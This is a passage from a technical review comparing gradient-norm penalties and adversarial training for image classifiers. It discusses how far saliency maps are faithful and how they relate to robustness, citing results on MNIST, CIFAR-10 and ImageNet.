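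A higher learning rate did as well as the penalty and took about a quarter of the training time. The explanation is that, near the end of training, stochastic gradient descent is stable only where the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is below about $2/\eta$ for a learning rate η, so a tenfold higher rate allows a tenth of the curvature. Low sensitivity to the weights then implies low sensitivity to the input, because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a change in the input has the same effect as some change in those weights. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that the factor linking the two sensitivities does not shrink as the learning rate rises. The study checked the second assumption only on a small MNIST network.

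The "ordinary" networks in the table used a deliberately cautious learning rate, so part of the penalty's advantage might disappear against a better-tuned baseline. Anyone evaluating a penalty should tune the learning rate separately for each network in the comparison.

The study also shows that stability can be a misleading goal, because breaking the network can make its map perfectly stable. Replacing the activations of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones cut the map's sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

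### The same function added to every logit

Many saliency maps show the gradient of a logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this gradient can be almost anything. Take any function $g(x)$ and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde z_k = z_k + g$. The probabilities don't change:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{z_k+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

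But the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$, and one can choose $\nabla g$ freely. In the earlier logistic example, let the positive class have the logit $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and the negative class the logit 0. The positive logit's gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), makes the first input look most important. Adding $10x_3$ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, −1, 10.5), which makes the third input look most important. The predictions stay the same. The loss gradient at a margin of 2 also stays at (−0.238, 0.119, −0.060), because it depends only on differences between logits.

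*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After a modification of this kind, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

That network was altered on purpose, and there is no evident reason for ordinary training to add such a function. But there is also no reason for ordinary training or a penalty on the loss gradient to remove one, because $g$ cancels out of both the loss and its gradient. The safest map to plot is therefore the gradient of a log probability or of the difference between two logits. The gradient of the logit difference also does not vanish when the network is confident, and it shows why the network chose one class over a particular alternative.

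The objection applies to only some of the evidence above. The edge correlations were almost the same for class scores and for the loss, so a shared function cannot explain them. The attack on the map used log probabilities, so the objection doesn't apply to it either. Bhusal and colleagues plotted the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so some of the differences they found could come from a part of the logits that doesn't affect the predictions.

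A weakness of loss gradients is that two networks that behave almost identically can have very different maps. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $m$ = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but each entry of the gradient can change by as much as 1. A gradient penalty discourages such ripples, which is a good theoretical reason to expect it to produce more meaningful maps.

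If logit gradients are so unconstrained, it is puzzling that they usually resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. If one treats $e^{z_k}$ as proportional to the probability density of images in class $k$, then $\nabla z_k$ shows how to make an image more typical of that class. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by starting from random inputs and following the logit gradient upwards. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.5% of the resulting images from an ordinary network and 80.1% of those from a network trained with a gradient-norm penalty. The penalised network's logit gradients thus contain more information about how the class looks. That would make its maps more attractive without making them explain the decision any better.

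### Removing pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret also ran a removal test on penalised networks. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average colour and measured accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels don't matter. The penalised network and one trained to model the density of the images directly both did better than the ordinary network.

This comparison has an obvious flaw, which they acknowledge. A penalised network is less sensitive to changes in general, so it may keep its accuracy no matter which pixels they remove. To separate the two effects, they used each network's map to choose which pixels to remove, then tested a single ordinary network on the resulting images. The penalised network's map again did better, even than the ordinary network's own map.

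The second test rules out robustness as the cause, but its result is strange for a test of faithfulness. A map computed from one network cannot show which pixels another network uses unless both use the same ones. More probably, the penalised network's gradients identify pixels that are useless for the task, which any competent network can lose without harm. To isolate faithfulness, one could compare the effect of removing the pixels each map selects with the effect of removing random pixels, using the same network. The difference would show what the map adds beyond the network's general tolerance of missing pixels.

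In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) applied DiffROAR, the retraining score described earlier. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the retrained networks saw less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the score was positive and rose with the perturbation budget used in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that ordinary gradients tend to concentrate in flat areas, which would explain the negative scores, since these areas contain little information about the object.

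Gradients from ordinary networks sometimes pass this test. Shah and colleagues found positive scores on SVHN, and Gong and colleagues later measured a small positive score on ImageNette. The retrained network may use pixels that the original network ignored, so a high score shows that the map finds informative pixels, but not that the original prediction depended on them.

### Feature leakage

To test this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were evidently using the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted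 both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they retrained the networks with the digit always on top, the leakage disappeared.

In a simplified version, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The classifier $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ is always right, but its gradient is 1 on all five inputs for every example, even though four of them are zero. A linear model has the same gradient for every example, while a network with a hidden layer could have a nonzero gradient only on the input that contains the signal. But Shah and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, there is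 a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in all the places where a signal could appear.

This gradient is faithful in one sense, because putting a value into an empty input would change the score. It misleads only readers who take the map to show which parts of *this* image produced the prediction, but most people read saliency maps that way.

The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower a signal of 1 to 0.65 and set the four empty inputs to −0.35 each. This makes the sum −0.75, and the classifier is wrong. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any input smaller than 0.35, which makes its gradient zero on the empty inputs. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a network trained against this budget did highlight only the signal. A gradient penalty also favours ignoring the empty inputs,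 but the range of ignored values can be much narrower. A network that ignored only inputs smaller than 0.01 would have an equally clean gradient but would still react to slightly larger values in the empty inputs.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, tested penalised networks on BlockMNIST. They measured leakage as the size of the integrated gradients in the uninformative block, which takes in changes much larger than those the plain gradient describes:

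| Training | Leakage | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.46 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 3.32 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.31 | 99.0 | 28.1 |
| Density penalty | 2.26 | 93.1 | 29.4 |

The gradient penalty made the network considerably more robust but reduced leakage by only 5%, compared with 37% for PGD training. Training on one-step attacks, which is equivalent to a gradient penalty to first order, reduced leakage only slightly more. These results fit the argument about narrow flat regions.

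The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method, which penalises the gradient of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its low leakage is hard to interpret because a network could reduce this penalty to zero by subtracting $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ from every logit, which would change the logits' gradients but not the predictions. The improvement in robust accuracy shows that training did more than shift the logits, but some of the drop in leakage may still come from that shift. The leakage score also depends on the scale of the logits, so a network with smaller logits would score better even if its explanations highlighted the same parts of the input.

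The result for the gradient penalty is also tentative. Yang and colleagues penalised the gradient of a single logit, which is a poorer target than the loss gradient. Their penalised network seems to have used ReLU, since softplus appears as a separate variant, and its clean accuracy fell to 94.6% on an easy task, which suggests that training went badly. A fairer test would repeat BlockMNIST with a loss-gradient penalty on a network with smooth activations, and measure what share of the map's total falls on the uninformative block. Anyone with their own images can run a similar check by pasting a meaningless patch where real evidence often appears, retraining, and seeing whether the map highlights the patch.

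## Whether better gradients cause robustness, and robustness better explanations

Robust networks tend to have gradients that look like the objects in their images, but this does not show that either property causes the other. Robustness might produce better gradients, better gradients might produce robustness, or a third property might produce both. If better gradients caused robustness, one could defend a network by training its saliency maps directly, and a clean map would be evidence that the network is robust.

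Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if they look to people like the object or its outlines. One test for alignment is to change an image step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network the result is a grainy version of the original image, while with an adversarially trained one it resembles the chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, so alignment is not unique to adversarial training.

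### Distance to the boundary and likeness to the image

For a linear classifier, robustness and alignment are the same quantity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a two-class model with the score $w \cdot x$, whose gradient is $w$. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\angle(x, w)|$$

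Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of an image and its gradient as the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between the two. In the earlier logistic example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), alignment equals the distance from the boundary. The input (1, 0, 0) has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.873, so its alignment is 0.873. The input (0.5, −0.5, 1) has the same alignment although it resembles the gradient less, because its cosine is only 0.713 but its length is 1.225. Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment also changes with the colour space and the normalisation of the pixels. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so even perfect alignment would not explain why it classifies one image differently from another.

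Part of the result carries over to deep networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles every logit, and it follows that each logit equals $x \cdot \nabla z_k(x)$. Bias terms add a remainder. Let $m$ be the gap between the predicted class's logit and that of the nearest rival, and β the part of the gap that comes from the biases. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary then satisfies

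$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{|x \cdot \nabla m|}{\|\nabla m\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|\nabla m\|_2}$$

The inequality implies that a network with a large estimated distance must have high alignment if the bias part is small, but high alignment does not guarantee a large distance, because the bias part can cancel the alignment. The bound is even looser for an ordinary saliency map, which shows the gradient of one logit rather than the gradient of the gap between logits.

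Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship between alignment and robustness on networks trained with Drucker and Le Cun's penalty at different strengths, 16 on MNIST and a series of fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They measured robustness as the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled the network, using PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a line search along the gradient on 1,000 images per network. All three attacks use gradients, so none is a good check for gradient masking. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it levelled off after an initial rise.

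Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's alignment did not visibly correlate with its estimated distance from the boundary. A user therefore cannot conclude from a clear map that the network classifies that image robustly. The correlation did hold image by image on MNIST, where the networks behaved almost like linear ones.

The difference suggests that a third property matters, namely how close the network is to linear around each image. As the penalty on the ImageNet networks increased, the typical size of $x \cdot \nabla m$ rose from about 40% of the logit gap to almost 100%. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, which would strengthen the link between robustness and alignment as well as increase both. On MNIST, this ratio started near 100% and fell below 50% in the most robust networks, at about the point where alignment stopped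 rising.

### Flat away from the data

The linear theory compares the gradient with the image, but a gradient can look meaningful without matching the image pixel by pixel. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares the gradient with the set of all realistic images. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all arrays. At any image, the gradient splits into a part along the surface, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. Moving along the surface produces another plausible image, while moving off it produces something like speckle.

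A network is off-manifold robust if changes off the surface affect its output much less than changes in general. For a small Gaussian change $u$, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \;\to\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

If the on-surface part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-surface part has length 4, then 16/25, or 64%, of the sensitivity is off the surface. Shrinking the off-surface part to 1 reduces its share to 10%. For small noise, then, off-manifold robustness and a gradient that lies along the surface are the same property measured in two ways, so neither can cause the other. A gradient penalty treats all directions alike, so why robust training produces this property still needs explaining.

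Srinivas and colleagues answer that the rest of the objective does not. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the squared penalty is a sum:

$$L + \lambda\|g\|_2^2 = \big(L + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2\big) + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$$

The training images all lie on the surface, and the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. Shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ therefore eventually raises the ordinary loss, but shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ does not. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not rigorous, because a real network cannot adjust the two parts independently.

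They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18s trained with a gradient-norm penalty, randomized smoothing or other robust methods, with ten random seeds for each. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularization, the networks reacted more to changes off the surface than to changes along it. Stronger regularization steadily reduced the off-surface reaction, while the on-surface reaction stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the on-surface reaction fell too, and clean accuracy dropped steeply with it.

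Perceptual alignment followed the same pattern. Srinivas and colleagues measured it by comparing the classifier's gradient with the direction that makes an image more probable, which they computed using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As regularization increased, the similarity between the two rose, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Too strong a penalty can therefore make gradients less readable, and the drop in clean accuracy is a sign that the penalty is too strong.

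On this account, clearer explanations and robustness both come from insensitivity to changes that move an input off the data surface. This insensitivity removes the speckle from the gradient map and the directions in which an ordinary network is easiest to attack. The evidence is a correlation across training strengths, but the pattern was the same for different regularization methods.

Gradient alignment supports only a limited claim about explanations. The gradient of an ideal classifier lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal, the part of a realistic image that carries information about the label. When they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary one. But their definition counts anything that predicts the label as signal, so a perfectly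 aligned gradient would highlight a coloured patch that appears only beside benign lesions. The diffusion reference is also cruder than the theory, because it describes whole images, including their backgrounds. High similarity to it shows that the gradient looks like part of a realistic image, but not that it isolates the evidence for the label.

### Training gradients to look right

Researchers have also tested the opposite direction by training networks to have good-looking gradients and then attacking them. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) introduced a training objective that directly promotes this alignment. The resulting networks were significantly more robust than ordinary ones, and better alignment brought more robustness. Adding the objective to adversarial training also improved robustness. The objective used images representative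 of each class as targets, and its benefit shrank on harder data. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the gains on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as small.

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps during training to imitate adversarial examples, and reports larger gains with finer maps. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, used a less direct method, JARN. A small extra network converts the classifier's input gradient into a picture, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real images. The classifier trains to fool the discriminator, which it can do only if its gradient contains enough information to produce something like the image. This also improved robustness. But Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial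 Robustness*, note that it is unclear whether JARN makes the networks any more interpretable, since the extra network may be largely responsible for how realistic the pictures look.

All such experiments have to deal with a confound that Etmann and colleagues foresaw. A term that pulls the gradient towards a target often shrinks the gradient too, and shrinking alone gives robustness. Noack and colleagues included controls for this. Their objective rewards a small angle between the correct logit's gradient and a target map, and separately penalises the gradient's size. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network. In one control they shuffled the pixels of each map, which destroys its meaning but keeps the size penalty, and in another they took the maps from an ordinary network. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 40-step PGD and three random restarts:

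| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ∞, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on the full Jacobian | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Smoothed maps from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network, shuffled | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Raw maps from a robust network | 85.4 | 39.9 | 8.2 |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
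| The robust network itself | 90.3 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

Shuffled maps gave about as much robustness as a plain Jacobian penalty, as one would expect if only the gradient's size mattered. Meaningful maps added 17 percentage points at 4/255, so the direction matters as well. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Robust accuracy fell as they shuffled more, even though the gradients became smaller.

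It is less clear that interpretability is the reason. The target maps came from an already robust network and may pass on its robustness whether or not people find them readable. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothed maps worked better than raw ones, and that smoothing adds only readability. But a smoothed map averages the robust network's gradients at 50 nearby points, so it also carries more information about how that network behaves around the image. Noack and colleagues also tuned the penalty strengths for the raw robust maps and reused them for all the others, which puts the controls at a disadvantage. On MNIST, the network trained on smoothed robust maps did better than the network that supplied them under the two largest ℓ∞ attacks, scoring 41.2% against 32.1% at a budget of 0.25. Noack and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does more than copy the robust network.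 They do not offer it as a practical defence, because it needs an adversarially trained network to supply the maps.

### Matching edges without a size penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoided both problems in 2024. They trained the gradient of a class's logit to match the image's edge map, which can be computed without a robust network, and used cosine similarity as the loss. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the objective did not directly penalise the gradient's size. At each step they sampled the class from the network's predicted probabilities.

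A Swin Transformer trained this way on ImageNet had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Under the same attack, accuracy is zero with ordinary training, 51.6% with a gradient-norm penalty and 56.1% with adversarial training. The 35.02% result is the best evidence that shaping the gradient can produce robustness, because it comes from a large dataset and a strong attack, and the training did not explicitly constrain the gradient's size.

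The saliency maps of the edge-trained network correlated more strongly with edges (0.61) than those of the two more robust networks (0.56 each). If robustness came from following edges, the more robust networks should have had the stronger correlations. This is evidence that alignment is not the whole cause of robustness.

Two variants of the loss failed, for instructive reasons. One compared the edge map with the saliency map that people actually look at, which uses absolute values. The other used the gradient of the loss. The following results are for a ResNet-50 with GeLU activations under ten-step PGD at 4/255, a weaker attack than AutoAttack:

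| Training | Similarity to edges | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 75.1 | 1.0 |
| Class gradient, with signs | 0.74 | 57.5 | 25.5 |
| Absolute saliency | 0.96 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Loss gradient | 0.00 | 74.2 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training | – | 59.4 | 38.2 |

The network trained on absolute saliency had nearly perfect saliency maps but almost no robustness. Its gradient was large along the edges, as intended, but the gradient's sign flipped from pixel to pixel, and taking absolute values hid the flips. Suppose an edge covers four pixels. The gradients (100, 100, 100, 100) and (100, −100, 100, −100) produce the same saliency map, and in both cases an attacker can shift the score by 4 by changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction.

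If brighter light raises all four pixels by 0.01, the score shifts by 4 with the first gradient and stays the same with the second. A large gradient with a constant sign would make the score swing with every change in lighting, so training has to keep it small for the network to classify well. A large gradient with alternating signs doesn't cause this problem, because natural images rarely vary in that pattern. This is probably why matching the signs brought robustness and matching the absolute values did not. It also agrees with the account of Srinivas and colleagues, since rapidly alternating changes mostly move an image off the surface of realistic images.

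The loss-gradient variant, whose similarity was still 0.00 after 27 epochs, may have failed because it had no easy way to raise that similarity. The edge map is the same whichever class the training step selects, so a network trained on its saliency map could raise the similarity by adding one function, with an edge-like gradient, to every logit. As the previous section showed, this changes neither the predictions nor the loss gradient, so it would add no robustness and would not help the loss-gradient variant. The successful network evidently did more than this, since it became robust. But its loss gradient correlated with edges much less (0.39) than its saliency map did, which suggests that some of its alignment came from such a shared function.

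Aligning the loss gradient with the image itself is possible, at least on small images. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) does this at the input and also aligns the gradient at each of the next layers with that layer's features. If the gradient is parallel to the image, changes perpendicular to the image do not affect the loss to first order. An attacker can still move along the gradient, but Lin and colleagues argue that this mostly rescales the image and does little harm.

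On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way kept 57.8% accuracy under APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, compared with 42.5% for an adversarially trained network. When APGD targeted particular wrong classes, the aligned network did worse, with 19.4% accuracy compared with 28.0%. Its 38-point drop suggests that much of its apparent robustness was gradient masking. Lin and colleagues also report that the undefended network kept 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, although APGD alone had reduced it to 0.1%. AutoAttack includes APGD, so their run must have failed. Their results do not show that alignment with the image defends a network better than adversarial training.

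### Methods that pursue both aims at once

If good maps do not guarantee robustness, nor robustness faithful maps, the natural course is to train for each explicitly. J-SIGR, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense*, combines two gradient penalties. One shrinks the whole Jacobian. The other shrinks the loss gradient only at pixels whose saliency is below a threshold β:

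$$L + \lambda_m\sum_{d:\,M_d \le \beta}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2 + \lambda_j\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Here $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. The saliency map $M$ is computed from the network's own gradient at a noisy copy of the image. An extra network, trained as in JARN, makes this gradient look like a real picture. The second penalty resembles an annotation penalty, except that the network generates the masks itself. This penalty can clean up a map, but it can't detect whether a highlighted region is a shortcut.

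Liu and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.6% under PGD, compared with 46.1% under PGD for adversarial training and 51.8% for JARN. These figures need caution because the attack had only seven steps and Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Elsewhere in the article, the same network has 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under FGSM. Accuracy also stopped falling once ε reached 0.5. A plateau well above chance at so large a budget means that the attack is failing, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the defence is sound.

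For evidence on interpretability, Liu and colleagues repeated the 2018 human study on altered digits. Subjects identified 20.2% of the J-SIGR images as the target digit, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary gradient penalty, a difference of a few judgements. The figures for the gradient penalty and defensive distillation are identical to those Ross and Doshi-Velez published. If Liu and colleagues reused those figures, they compared different groups of people. Like the original, the study did not test explanations.

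Explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT) is more recent and has more informative controls. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add three terms to the ordinary loss:

- An adversarial term keeps the predictions and the Grad-CAM map the same when PGD alters the image.
- An explanation term pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a guide map.
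- A third term requires correct predictions and consistent maps on blends of two images from the same class, and favours sparse maps.

The guide map is the image in greyscale, which avoids the need for annotators but also means that bright pixels count as important. For a dark dog on a pale floor, for example, the guide highlights the floor rather than the dog.

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight sets of photographs, four from VLCS and four from wildlife cameras at numbered locations. They measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the correct class's probability when one removes the region that the map highlights. A higher score means that the network relied more on that region. Robust accuracy is under ten-step PGD with ε = 0.02, about 5/255:

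| Dataset | Ordinary: robust (%) | Gradient penalty: robust (%) | EGAT: robust (%) | EGAT without explanation term: robust (%) | EGAT: comprehensiveness | Without explanation term: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5 | 71.7 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 9.65 | 3.40 |
| LabelMe | 4.2 | 4.0 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 19.71 | 26.28 |
| SUN09 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 16.40 | 23.49 |
| VOC2007 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 25.70 | 24.81 |
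| Location 38 | 9.8 | 41.9 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 62.75 | 63.49 |
| Location 43 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 57.02 | 60.45 |
| Location 46 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 58.44 | 37.73 |
| Location 100 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 86.47 | 59.66 |

The results do not consistently show that robustness comes from one term and better explanations from the other. Caltech101 fits that pattern, since dropping the explanation term hardly affected robust accuracy but cut comprehensiveness by almost two thirds. However, comprehensiveness was higher *without* the explanation term on four of the eight datasets, and robust accuracy was higher without it on five. The greyscale guide may be the cause. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with human-drawn guides, accuracy on new kinds of photographs rose considerably, in one case from 46.6% to 56.8%.

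Dropping the adversarial term had a far larger effect. On datasets other than Caltech101, robust accuracy fell to between 4% and 36%, from 42% to 56% with the full method. Guiding the explanations added little robustness by itself, at least with coarse Grad-CAM maps, which only loosely constrain the pixel-level gradient.

The gradient-penalised baseline, an implementation of Ross and Doshi-Velez's method, did poorly. It was more robust than ordinary training on five datasets, but clearly so only on Caltech101 and Location 38, and it was less robust on three. It also lowered comprehensiveness on five datasets. On Location 46 its clean accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training, so the penalty was probably too strong there or the training unstable. A standard ResNet-50 has ReLU activations, which work poorly with the penalty, and Chen and colleagues list the same learning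 rate for all methods. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about adding the penalty to a standard network without adjusting anything else, but weak evidence about how a well-trained network with the penalty would perform.

EGAT's own robustness is also not firmly established. Chen and colleagues tested it against FGSM, FGSM with momentum, PGD and an attack based on an image generator, but not against AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack. Doubling the PGD budget to 0.04 left the wildlife networks with only about 10% to 20% accuracy.

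## Choosing between the penalty and adversarial training

A fair comparison of a gradient-norm penalty and adversarial training uses the same network, similar training recipes and the same attack. In the best such comparison, from 2024, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on ImageNet and took 63% as much time per batch. Earlier penalties had done much worse. The 2024 result covers only one moderate perturbation budget and one medium-sized network, and adversarial training has reached considerably higher robust accuracy on larger networks.

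### ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a pretrained Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, and trained it for 100 epochs with each method. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.75 |
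| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 8 | 2.94 |

The gap in robust accuracy is 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. The two smaller gaps probably understate the penalty's disadvantage, because all three comparisons use a network adversarially trained on attacks of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that training on smaller attacks might widen those two gaps.

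For larger budgets, up to 32/255, they used 100-step PGD, which takes less time than AutoAttack. The gap grew with the budget but stayed below ten points. This is only limited reassurance, because both accuracies were falling towards zero and the gap was a growing share of the accuracy that remained.

An outside group has since measured networks of both kinds on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list these results for Swin Transformers, again at 4/255:

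| Network | Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty (2024) | 79.1 | 53.1 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial (2022) | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial, MIMIR (2024) | 77.6 | 57.7 |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty (2024) | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial, MIMIR (2024) | 79.0 | 61.4 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial, 300 epochs | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The penalised Swin-B is far ahead of the 2022 network and 4.6 points behind the 2024 one, which agrees well with the original comparison. The penalised Swin-B on the RobustBench leaderboard is probably the version penalised on clean images. The adversarially trained Swin-L in the last row scored 2.7 points higher on these 1,000 images than the 59.6% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list for it, so the images are rather easy. Subtracting 2.7 points from the penalised network's 53.1% leaves about 50%, which is close to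 the 51.6% of the version penalised on clean images and well below the 56.5% of the version penalised on attacked ones.

The results for the larger Swin-L are less favourable to the penalty. The gap in the last comparison is 6.8 points, and the penalised network no longer has an advantage in clean accuracy. Longer training may account for part of this, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' standard schedule was 100 epochs. With 1,000 images, a difference of one or two points could also be due to chance.

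### CIFAR-10

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Both defended networks trained for 300 epochs and faced ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255:

| Training | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.38 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.74 | 46.66 | 39.60 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 69.81 | 48.85 | 42.05 |

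Here the penalty looks better, with 7.9 points more clean accuracy and 2.5 points less robust accuracy than adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is low. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD, so adversarial training can also trade some robustness for clean accuracy. The size of the attacks used in training is also unclear. The results table labels the adversarial baseline ε = 4, although the test attacks used 8/255. If the label is right, the baseline trained on attacks half the size of those in the test, which would make its low clean accuracy even harder to explain. The small difference in robustness is believable, but confirming the penalty's advantage in clean accuracy would require a better-tuned baseline.

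The 2019 results were weaker. Finlay and Oberman compared their finite-difference penalty with seven-step adversarial training on a larger CIFAR-10 network with ReLU activations. They used 1,000 images and attacks older than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high:

| Training | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
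| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, trained at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

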